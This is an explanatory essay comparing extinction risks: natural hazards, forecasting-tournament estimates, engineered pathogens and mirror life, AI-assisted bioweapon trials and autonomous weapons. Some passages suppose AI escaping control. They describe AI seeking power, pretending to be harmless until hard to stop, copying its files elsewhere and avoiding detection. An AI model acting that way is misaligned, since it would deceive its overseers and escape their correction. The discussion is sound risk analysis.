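Adding up known natural hazards would miss any that scientists haven't discovered. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, avoided this problem by starting from how long humans have lasted. If the chance of extinction is the same every year, the chance of surviving for *t* years is

chance of survival = e^(−μt)

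where μ is the yearly extinction rate and e is about 2.718. Suppose μ is 1 in 87,000. Over 200,000 years, μt is 200,000 ÷ 87,000, or about 2.3, and e^(−2.3) is about 0.10. Our species would have had a 10 percent chance of lasting this long. Any higher rate would have given it less than that, so higher rates are hard to reconcile with the fact that we are here.

A stricter test, or a longer record, gives different limits:

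| Record of survival | Yearly rate that gives a 10% chance of lasting so long | Yearly rate that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, dated from older fossils in Morocco, 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. The 10 percent is the chance that humans would have survived if the rate were that high, not the chance that the rate is that high.

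This calculation may be biased, because only survivors can do it. If a species needed 200,000 years to develop science, every species that checked its record would find a long one, however dangerous its world had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that in a very dangerous world, the few species that survived to develop science would mostly have done so unusually early, and would find a short record. In their main models, the bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two. It becomes serious only if developing science early was almost impossible, which seems unlikely because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

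*Extinction of the human species* also cites the risk researcher Seth Baum, who cautions that our ancestors survived eruptions without depending on power grids or global trade, so their record doesn't show how well a modern civilisation would cope.

The method can't produce a useful limit for a new technology, because it works only if the danger has stayed the same or fallen over the whole period. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and putting that into the same formula rules out only extinction rates above about 1 in 35 a year, far higher than anyone thinks the risk is. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so *t* is zero and the chance of having survived so far is 100 percent whatever the rate is. Our survival is therefore no evidence about the rate. We can't infer much from surviving decades of weaker AI either, since those systems couldn't have taken over.

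### Nuclear war and pandemics

No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so researchers look at times they came close. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, Kennedy's odds would imply an extinction risk that year of at least 1 in 3,000. This is more than four times the highest of their limits for all natural causes together, 1 in 14,000, and more than 250 times the lowest, 1 in 870,000. But odds are much harder to estimate from near misses than from eruptions, because nobody can rerun a crisis to see how often it ends in war. Kennedy's odds were a guess, although he was better placed than most people to make one.

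Researchers use climate models to estimate the effects of nuclear war. According to *Extinction of the human species*, one team estimated that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between Russia and the United States. Most would starve because smoke would block the sunlight that crops need. Another team predicted much less smoke and milder effects. The review considers nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly.

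Pandemics have a longer history, which provides reasonable evidence that a natural pandemic could be terrible but is very unlikely to kill everyone. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 percent of the world's population, and diseases that European colonists brought to the Americas killed about 90 percent of the people already living there. Disease contributed to 3.7 percent of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008.

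The historical record is much weaker evidence about germs that people design to be worse than natural ones. Researchers rely on expert judgement to estimate this risk, and experts disagree widely. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pathogen at 1 in 30 over a century. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who study biological risks, called the likelihood of extinction from one "extremely low" but did not rule it out.

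### Turning an argument about AI into a number

With AI, one method is to break the argument into steps, give each a probability and multiply. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this for the period up to 2070. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up forecasts of AI risk with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists his first four steps:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically (65 percent).
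2. People have strong incentives to build and use them (80 percent).
3. Making systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than making ones that do but still look attractive to use (40 percent).
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage, perhaps more than $1 trillion (65 percent).

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying them gives about 14 percent, and further steps bring the chance of an existential catastrophe down to about 5 percent.

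The four probabilities Carlsmith multiplied are opinions. Raising each by ten percentage points would increase the result from 14 percent to 25 percent, and lowering each by ten points would reduce it to 6 percent. The method is still useful because a critic can see which step to dispute.

The other method is to ask many people. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed experts on global catastrophes at Oxford in 2008, and the research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers. The Texas Orator's *Our Final Invention?* (2024) reports the median answer from what appears to be AI Impacts' 2022 survey, and *Extinction of the human species* gives a result from a later one with 2,778 respondents. The most detailed figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which reported results separately for superforecasters and for experts on each subject. The Institute's *Announcing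 "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the totals for all causes, and readers discuss further results below it. More recent figures come from individuals. Gunitsky's *We're all going to die?* (2026) collects several that were in the news that September.

| Estimate | Horizon | Outcome | AI | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey, 2008 | 2100 | Human extinction | 5% | Engineered pandemics 2%; all causes 19% |
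| Ord, 2020 | 2120 | Existential catastrophe, including permanent loss of humanity's potential | 10% | Engineered pathogens 3.3%; nuclear war 0.1%; natural pathogens 0.01%; other natural hazards 0.01%; all causes 17% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 2100 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.38% | Nuclear weapons 0.074%; engineered pathogens 0.01%; natural pathogens 0.0018%; natural hazards 0.0043%; all causes 1% |
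| Tournament experts, 2022 | 2100 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 3% | Nuclear weapons 0.55%; all causes 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 2100 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2.13% | Nuclear weapons 4%; natural pathogens 1%; engineered pathogens 0.8%; natural hazards 0.05%; all causes 9% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 2100 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 12% | All causes 20% |
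| AI researchers, probably AI Impacts 2022, in the Texas Orator | Long run, no date | "Extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | 5% | Not asked |
| AI Impacts, published 2024 | No date | Extinction or something equally bad | 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance | Not asked |
| Individuals quoted by Gunitsky, 2026 | None stated | AI destroys humanity | Geoffrey Hinton 10–20%; Elon Musk 20%; Dario Amodei 10–25% | None given |

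Ord's definition includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, so his figure for AI should be higher than a figure for extinction alone. Estimates for the long run should also be higher than estimates for this century. But differences in definition and deadline can't explain the whole gap between 0.38 percent and 10 percent, because the tournament's superforecasters and experts differed by a factor of eight on the same question with the same deadline.

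### The tournament of 2022

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on various threats to humanity. Only about 30 AI experts answered the questions about AI. Participants made their own forecasts first, then discussed them in teams and revised them. The Institute offered prizes for good written explanations as well as for accuracy.

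The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament couldn't pay participants at the time for being right about 2100, so for distant questions it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict what other participants will say and the most accurate of these predictions earn rewards. Those who did best at this gave lower odds of disaster. AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI was 3 percent overall, but 0.24 percent among the fifth with the best scores.

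That is a weaker reason to prefer the lower figures than it looks, because it rests on five experts. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting one another. They are a fairly small group who have often discussed forecasts together, so this may show only that they know how their friends think.

The teams argued about many questions that also divide people elsewhere, such as whether AI could reach remote communities. Some participants suggested that a powerful AI might look for resources in space and leave Earth alone. Others worried that several AI systems might kill people while fighting over resources.

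After four months, hardly anyone had changed their mind. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think participants mostly looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

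The second finding is more convincing because the researchers could check the error. The first has an innocent explanation, since someone who expects a takeoff in the 2040s would reasonably make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100.

Some participants blamed the format. Commenting on the Institute's announcement, they described slow exchanges with mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled waiting more than a week for feedback. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of superforecasters. But the format probably isn't the main reason, because the two sides also barely moved in the Institute's 2023 project, which included video calls.

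Rosenberg and colleagues concluded from that project that the disagreement went beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what has happened to other animals when a more intelligent species arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps. Another hundred hours of debate would probably not change either starting point.

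### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025, the Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. On AI, both groups had expected too little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
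|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average the experts gave these results about a 25 percent chance and the superforecasters about 10 percent. The experts were clearly less wrong.

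The rest of the results don't support trusting the experts about extinction too. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both expected too much progress in green technology. The typical individual forecaster in either group did worse than a simple rule that nothing would change. Most importantly, people's accuracy on these questions had almost no relation to how likely they thought extinction was.

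The misses do weaken low estimates that depend on powerful AI arriving late. In a follow-up survey after the tournament, the Institute asked participants to suppose that by 2070 cheap AI could do any work a human can. On that assumption, the superforecasters who replied gave a median chance of human extinction by 2100 of 1 percent, compared with their earlier 0.225 percent for extinction by AI. Among AI experts it was 6 percent, compared with 2 percent. (These figures differ slightly from the main results because not everyone replied.) By the superforecasters' own reasoning, faster progress should therefore raise their estimate several times over, though the estimate would still be well below the experts'.

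More of the forecasting questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Bostrom has said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent.

### Are these numbers worth anything?

Gunitsky, a political scientist, objects that such figures confuse risk with uncertainty. People face risk when they know the distribution of outcomes, as in a lottery, and uncertainty when they have no past cases from which to estimate it. He thinks existential threats involve uncertainty, and that stating their odds as percentages creates "an illusion of precision". He doesn't object to people giving numbers, as long as everyone understands that these describe a person's confidence.

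He is right about AI, and his point partly applies to every hazard in the table. The frequency of super-eruptions is measured, but the chance that one would end civilisation for good is a judgement. Even if every super-eruption killed everyone, the chance of extinction from one before 2100 would be only about 1 in 230, because they are so rare. No measured frequency puts a similar limit on an estimate for AI.

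The choice of forecasters can also skew the estimates. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters, according to a reader who went through the full results. The movement has long treated AI as a leading danger, and people who already worried about extinction were probably keener to spend months discussing it. Low estimates can reflect the choice of forecasters too. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public website with a good record, gave a 1.9 percent chance of extinction by AI by 2100, five times the tournament superforecasters' figure.

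Wording may matter even more. In the Institute's survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One likely reason is that percentages make people think of numbers between 1 and 99. An employee of the Institute expected a smaller effect among experts, who had mostly formed their views already, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect would matter. If a change of format lowered the AI experts' answers by a factor of a thousand, their 3 percent would become 0.003 percent.

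Critics have also examined Ord's figures individually. Thorstad, for example, argues that those for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high. For an engineered pandemic to kill everyone, a lethal enough germ has to be biologically possible, someone has to learn how to make it, a group has to want to release it and succeed, public health measures have to fail, and medicine has to fail. If each of these five conditions had a 50 percent chance, the overall probability would be about 3 percent, close to Ord's figure. At 20 percent each, it would be about 0.03 percent.

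This makes Ord's estimate look high, since a 50% chance at every step seems generous. But the steps aren't independent. A laboratory that could design an exceptionally lethal germ might also be able to make it resist vaccines, so the last steps could be much more likely once the first had happened.

The lowest estimate for AI that Hadshar lists is James Fodor's 0.0005 percent by 2120, which is 20,000 times lower than Ord's. Critics of Ord's AI figure have pointed to the long history of researchers expecting too much from AI too soon. That was a fair point in 2020, but it is much weaker now that forecasters have spent several years expecting too little. Ord says his figures are meant to show only the right order of magnitude.

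The best reply to all these objections is that people who make decisions can't avoid estimating the odds. A government that spends nothing on a danger is acting as though the danger were negligible, even if no one has written down a probability. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Institute's research director, says that policy debates already assume these risks are large enough to matter, usually without anyone stating a figure. Published forecasts give people something definite to disagree with. He compares them with the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s.

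The comparison with inflation forecasts only partly holds, because economists soon find out what inflation was and can learn which forecasters to trust. Nobody will get that kind of feedback about extinction. Karger accepts that researchers don't yet know how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events. The reply therefore justifies recording the estimates but doesn't make them more accurate.

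An exact figure may also matter less than people expect. The tournament asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers. Both superforecasters and experts gave the largest share to AI, although the superforecasters put the chance of extinction by AI below 1 percent. Hadshar suggests they thought work on AI risk was underfunded compared with work on other dangers. When the Institute asked them after the tournament to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these dangers, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk and put AI second.

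### Which rankings survive

The most secure ranking puts human-made dangers above natural ones as causes of extinction. Every row of the table that allows the comparison supports it, and so does the record of human survival, which limits how high the natural risk can be. Over the 78 years from the tournament to 2100, the upper limit of 1 in 87,000 a year gives about 0.09 percent for all natural causes combined. The superforecasters' estimate for AI alone is four times that. Someone who accepted Fodor's figure could still rank AI below natural hazards, but would have to reject all the surveys.

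Both groups in the tournament and Ord also rank AI above nuclear war as a cause of extinction. The superforecasters' evidence is more useful here because the same people judged both hazards. Participants who gave high odds for one danger tended to give high odds for the others, so the numbers partly reflect general pessimism. Comparing two answers from the same people removes much of that. The experts' figures for AI and nuclear weapons came from different specialists, who may each have overestimated the danger they study.

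The order changes if the question is about mass death instead of extinction. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Their figures imply that about one in six AI catastrophes of that size would go on to cause extinction, compared with about one in 54 nuclear catastrophes. The same forecasts could therefore put nuclear war first on a list of global catastrophic risks and AI first on a list of existential risks.

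Estimates disagree on whether nuclear war or engineered pathogens pose the greater risk. Ord thought engineered pathogens about 33 times more likely than nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, while superforecasters thought nuclear weapons about seven times more likely to cause extinction. The tournament collected especially little data on pathogens because its funders worried that discussing them could spread dangerous information. The Institute left the question out of the main debate and asked it only once, in a survey afterwards.

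AI's high ranking may also reflect risks other than takeoff. The tournament asked about extinction caused by AI, which could include accidents and misuse, and we can't tell from these surveys how much of the estimated risk comes from takeoff.

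## Comparison with engineered pathogens

People who compare AI takeoff with a more familiar hazard often choose engineered pathogens, because the two have a lot in common. People make both, and both can spread by copying. A virus copies itself inside the cells it infects, and an AI system is a set of files that can be copied to another computer. Both come from research with large benefits. For example, the skills for altering a virus also help people make vaccines. Both get cheaper to produce as tools improve. Either could escape by accident or be released on purpose.

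Even in how they copy themselves, AI systems and pathogens are only roughly similar. Ordinary bodies contain what a pathogen needs to multiply, but the most capable AI systems need large numbers of specialised chips to run. Such a system could copy its files to far more places than those where it could run.

The comparison also doesn't mean the two are equally likely to cause disaster. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* notes that forecasters in the 2022 tournament rated biological risks below AI.

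### Where the likeness holds and where it fails

Biologists have much more evidence about the risk from engineered pathogens than AI researchers have about takeoff. Natural pandemics have shown how fast a disease can cross the world. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues note in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024) that accidents happen fairly regularly even in high-containment laboratories. But nobody has shown that an engineered pathogen ever caused a pandemic, so worst-case estimates involve extrapolating from natural diseases. Takeoff has no natural equivalent, except perhaps what happened to other animals when humans arrived.

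The comparison is weakest on intention, because a virus has no goals. It adapts only through random mutations that happen to spread, though sometimes fast enough to make last year's vaccine less effective. Unlike a virus, a hostile superintelligence might learn about planned defenses and prepare for them, or pretend to be harmless until it was hard to stop. Human attackers can plan too, but they can't steer a contagious pathogen once they have released it, and most governments have a strong reason not to try because it might kill their own people.

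Both hazards could go unnoticed at first. In November 2025 RAND described a study of three catastrophic pathogens, one of which spreads widely before anyone has symptoms. Monitoring for any unusual germ, including unknown ones, could give early warning. An AI system, unlike a germ, might try to avoid detection. But takeoff is easier to detect in one respect, because it depends on faster AI research. Evaluators with access to a company's records can look for that speedup before a dangerous system exists, as METR did at Anthropic.

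Many defences against disease work whatever the germ's origin, but nobody has comparable defences against a superintelligence. RAND recommends stockpiling respirators and air-cleaning systems, partly to protect the people who keep hospitals, power and water running. It also recommends research on safe zones where people could live for long periods, for a scenario in which a pathogen multiplies in the environment and threatens animals and plants as well as people.

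More people could probably cause a biological disaster than a takeoff. Any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry could make biological weapons, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)*, and private groups might try as well. Only a few companies can currently afford to train the most advanced AI, which should make takeoff easier to regulate, at least at first. But those companies are legal businesses whose investors want more capable AI, while there is no such investor demand for deadlier viruses.

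The law on biological weapons would be hard to adapt to takeoff. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. A vaccine laboratory may therefore keep a germ that would be illegal in a weapons laboratory. A treaty that restricted AI according to its purpose in the same way would cover a government that built AI to attack people, but not a company that caused a takeoff while trying to cure cancer. To prevent takeoff, a treaty would have to restrict the capability itself, whatever its purpose.

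### Warnings before a disaster

Biologists have several times called for restraint before a disaster happened. In the early 1970s, after researchers learned to join DNA from different organisms (recombinant DNA), some of them called for a moratorium until they could assess the risks. In 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed that the research should continue under strict guidelines. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025), these guidelines influenced the rules of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research.

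Recombinant DNA is now routine, and the disasters people feared haven't happened. The episode is good evidence that scientists can pause promising work and restart it with rules, but weaker evidence that the rules prevented a disaster, because the technique may have been fairly safe all along. Asilomar was also an easier case than AI. Many of the researchers depended on public money, so funders could enforce the guidelines. Researchers could also begin with cautious experiments and relax the rules as results came in. AI developers can also test weaker systems first, but people who fear takeoff doubt that the results would hold for a superintelligence.

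The Biological Weapons Convention followed a campaign against weapons that already existed. In 1967 four scientists took the White House a letter with more than 5,000 signatures, including 17 from Nobel Prize winners. According to Kramer's *Over 5000 Scientists Ask President To Ban Chemical-Biological Warfare*, the letter asked President Johnson to stop using chemical weapons in Vietnam and to declare that the United States would not start biological warfare. President Nixon renounced biological weapons two years later. The Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. How much the scientists contributed is hard to say, since governments also had military reasons to give up the weapons.

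About 190 countries now belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, but it has no formal system for checking that they obey it. The Soviet Union violated it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation recounts that a decade of work on verification failed in 2001 when the United States rejected a draft agreement.

Countries are trying again to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention before a review conference in 2027. In August 2026 a working group made progress on a system for reviewing new science but remained divided over when countries may refuse to share biological materials and technology. It had five days of negotiation left, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). When a meeting of the group opened on 7 December, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, pointed out that the Convention still had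 no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new technology, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports.

The Soviet case suggests that a treaty against superintelligence would need verification from the start. This might be easier for AI, because training the largest models takes enormous data centres, whereas a state can hide a biological weapons programme inside an ordinary drug factory. That advantage would shrink if better software let developers do the same work with fewer chips.

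Mirror life is the closest biological parallel to takeoff, because it doesn't exist yet either. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) says scientists might be able to create it in the next 10 to 30 years. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had spent years working towards mirror life, warned in *Science* against creating it.

Adamala and colleagues feared that immune systems would struggle to recognise mirror bacteria, and that the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check couldn't attack mirror ones. The mirror bacteria might then spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Medicines and resistant crops could protect only some of the victims, because nobody could deploy them throughout nature.

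Most of the group were sceptical of the danger at first. They concluded that nobody should make mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that the bacteria would be safe, even with built-in safeguards, because someone could later remove them. They did not ask for new limits on most work with individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

Scientists and funders responded quickly. Two of the authors wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar appeal after another meeting at Asilomar, in February 2025. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that several American funders said they would not pay for such work and that a UNESCO committee recommended a global moratorium. The American National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records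 a workshop on the subject. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board advised putting international guardrails in place well before mirror life becomes possible.

Ireland found no sign of a moratorium by February 2026, and today's researchers holding back from the work doesn't stop others from taking it up later.

Some scientists think the danger of mirror life is exaggerated. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that the evidence that mirror cells would evade the immune system isn't strong, and that several common antibiotics should work on them. Early computer simulations suggest that few antibiotics would, according to the same article. Researchers can test much of this with individual mirror molecules, without making anything alive.

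Kalra, Crawford and colleagues at RAND argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) that governments must act before the first mirror organism exists, because the first successful experiment might make containment impossible. They expect few reliable warning signs, so adjusting policy as evidence comes in would offer little protection.

The case against building a superintelligence has the same structure. But Nidhi Kalra is also one of the RAND researchers who did not consider AI an irreversible threat at present, so someone can accept this reasoning for one technology without accepting it for the other. One difference is that biologists can explain why an immune system might miss a mirror bacterium, and critics like Perrin can dispute the explanation, while descriptions of how a superintelligence would overcome human resistance are much vaguer.

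Mirror life is also only a partial precedent for AI because people lose very little by giving up mirror bacteria. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the 2024 warning, told BBC Science Focus that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are the reverse, so regulators can look for a line between the two. In AI, the ability to do difficult research with little human help is one of the most valuable capabilities and also the one that could drive a takeoff, so companies have far more to lose by giving it up.

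Oehm's advice on where to draw the line is more useful for AI. He warns against putting it just before the worst outcome, because even a slight breach would then put the world at risk. For takeoff, that might mean limiting how much AI research may be automated, with the limit well short of full automation.

### AI that helps people make pathogens

The two hazards overlap when someone uses AI to help make a biological weapon. This misuse requires neither a takeoff nor an AI with goals of its own.

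In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's answers under several assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
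|---|---|
| None about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of practical problem-solving | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with strong safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures to stop users from tricking AI models into giving dangerous help, and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The superforecasters and the experts gave similar answers about AI's effect on the risk.

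If the risk stayed at 0.3 percent a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade would be about 3 percent. At 1.5 percent a year, it would be about 14 percent. An epidemic of this size could be far smaller than COVID-19, so these figures are not comparable with estimates of extinction from AI.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, when the Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio compared them. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the yearly risk had already risen to about 1.5 percent. But the test measures knowledge, and making a virus also takes practical skill.

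Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested that skill directly by giving 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory work relevant to making a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models from mid-2025, some without their usual biological safeguards. About four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all the core tasks, compared with about five without it (6.6 percent). Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is good evidence against a huge benefit from those models, but with so few successes it could easily have missed a moderate one.

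The result surprised most of the 77 forecasters Parry and colleagues had asked to predict it. Their median forecast was that 27 percent would succeed with AI and 12 percent without it. Virologists overestimated the most, and superforecasters came closest. After learning the result, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They said they would put it at 0.7 percent if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

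The forecasters' estimates also moved closer together, which hardly happened in the debates about extinction by AI. The trial's result may not explain all of this change, because the forecasters had also seen one another's forecasts. Still, the result was a fact they could agree on, and nobody has found an equivalent experiment for takeoff.

Parry and colleagues' survey came after o3 had matched the virologists. The 2025 experts' answers implied a risk of 1.5 percent at that point, but the starting estimate in the new survey was 0.3 percent. The two surveys asked different people slightly different questions, but the gap suggests that the 2025 experts overestimated how much a good test score would change their minds.

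These results are already dated, because the models in the trial came out more than a year ago and models have improved a great deal since. Forecasters expected only 7 percent of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. But forecasters have often underestimated AI, so a new trial would be much more informative than their predictions.

Specialised AI tools for biology add to the risk from chatbots. In the same November 2025 newsletter, RAND describes an index of these tools that it built with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy group. From more than 1,100 tools, the researchers chose 57 of the most advanced for detailed study and rated 13 as a high priority for reducing risk. Many of the riskiest are open source, so safeguards on commercial chatbots wouldn't cover them.

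In the latest official warning, an address on 7 December 2026, Guterres said AI risked greatly increasing the threat of biological weapons. These weapons "could unleash a catastrophe from which the world never recovers," he said, as quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026). He was urging diplomats to strengthen a treaty, so the speech is better evidence of political concern than of how much AI helps an attacker.

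### How the biological route changes the argument about AI

The scenario of an AI-assisted biological attack makes catastrophic AI risk easier to believe in. Most people have lived through a pandemic, and the scenario requires only a malicious person and an AI system that can help. It also answers the complaint that nobody can explain how AI would kill people. This may be one reason the Lancet Commission's AI entry mentions bioweapons.

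But this story is an argument about misuse, not loss of control, and the two risks call for different safeguards. A model could refuse every request for help with a virus and still pursue goals nobody intended after a takeoff. An AI that perfectly followed its user's instructions would solve much of the loss-of-control problem, but it would also be very useful to a terrorist.

Treating the two as one danger also makes evidence easy to misread. If campaigners rely mainly on bioweapons to show that AI is dangerous, a result like Active Site's will seem to refute their whole case, although the trial didn't test anything about takeoff. If a later trial found that AI helped novices a great deal, that wouldn't show that AI systems have dangerous goals.

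Some measures would help with both dangers. RAND researchers studying extinction could not rule out a scenario in which an AI used pathogens to kill everyone. Such an AI might have to order synthetic DNA or persuade someone else to, so screening orders would make an attack harder. Respirators and clean air would save lives whoever released the pathogen. But these measures would not help people regain control of an AI system, and they would be irrelevant if it could take power without a pathogen.

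## Comparison with autonomous and nuclear weapons

People use "killer robots" to mean both autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision for each attack, and a superintelligence that escapes human control. The AI researcher Andrew Ng was talking about superintelligence in 2015 when he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A few months later, newspapers reported that thousands of researchers wanted to ban killer robots, by which the researchers meant weapons such as armed drones.

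### Two dangers with one name

When it works, an autonomous weapon does what its users want. A commander decides to use it and chooses the area, the time and the kind of target. The weapon then searches with cameras or other sensors and attacks whatever fits the description. The harm comes from the users' intentions or from mistakes, such as software that misidentifies a tractor as a tank. A superintelligence out of control would be pursuing a goal its makers never intended. No commander would have chosen the attack, and the system might not need weapons.

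The scale of harm also differs. A small drone kills one person or a few, so killing a million people would take roughly a million successful drones. Autonomous drones don't each need an operator, so the limit is how many someone can build and launch. Nobody can estimate the harm from a superintelligence this way, because it would depend on what the system managed to control.

Simple autonomous weapons have existed for decades. The American Phalanx gun, which entered service in 1980, can fire automatically at missiles approaching a ship. Israel's Harpy drone circles until it detects a radar station and then dives into it.

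It is harder to establish how often such weapons select people as targets. In 2021, UN investigators reported that forces in Libya had used drones able to attack without a link to an operator, but did not make clear whether any had killed someone in that mode. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that countries are already using weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that armed forces have deployed such drones in a few instances but not widely. These reports are hard to check because some drones can operate with or without human approval, and the wreckage may not show which mode the user chose.

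Autonomous weapons already exist because they need only narrow abilities, such as recognising a vehicle and steering towards it, which a cheap chip can do. A superintelligence would have to surpass people at nearly everything, and nobody has built one. Armies could therefore use autonomous weapons widely without a takeoff, which could itself begin at a company that had never made a weapon.

### The campaign for a ban

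Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013. The next year, governments began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately.

AI researchers joined the campaign against autonomous weapons in July 2015 with an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. They argued that these weapons would be feasible within years and would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", because armies could mass-produce them without costly or scarce materials. They expected the weapons to reach terrorists and dictators through the black market. The signatories wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". They also worried that military use would turn the public against AI and deprive people of its benefits.

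The institute illustrated the danger in November 2017 with *Slaughterbots*, a short film produced with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In the film, an executive demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive into the person's skull. Unknown attackers later use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and students. No machine in the film rebels or has a goal of its own. Russell explains at the end that the technology already exists in separate pieces.

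Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who studies military technology, objected that the film assumed governments would mass-produce such drones, let terrorists get thousands of them and develop no defences. He pointed out that even nets could stop a small drone. Russell and colleagues replied that defences might not keep up with cheap mass production. The war in Ukraine has since supported parts of both arguments. Factories make small attack drones in enormous numbers and soldiers hang nets over roads to stop them, but the war has not produced anonymous massacres like those in the film.

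In 2016 the CCW's members created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. In 2023 it concluded that states should limit the types of targets such weapons attack and the duration and scope of their operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Neither the principles nor the conclusions were binding. Supporters also took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no single country can block a resolution.

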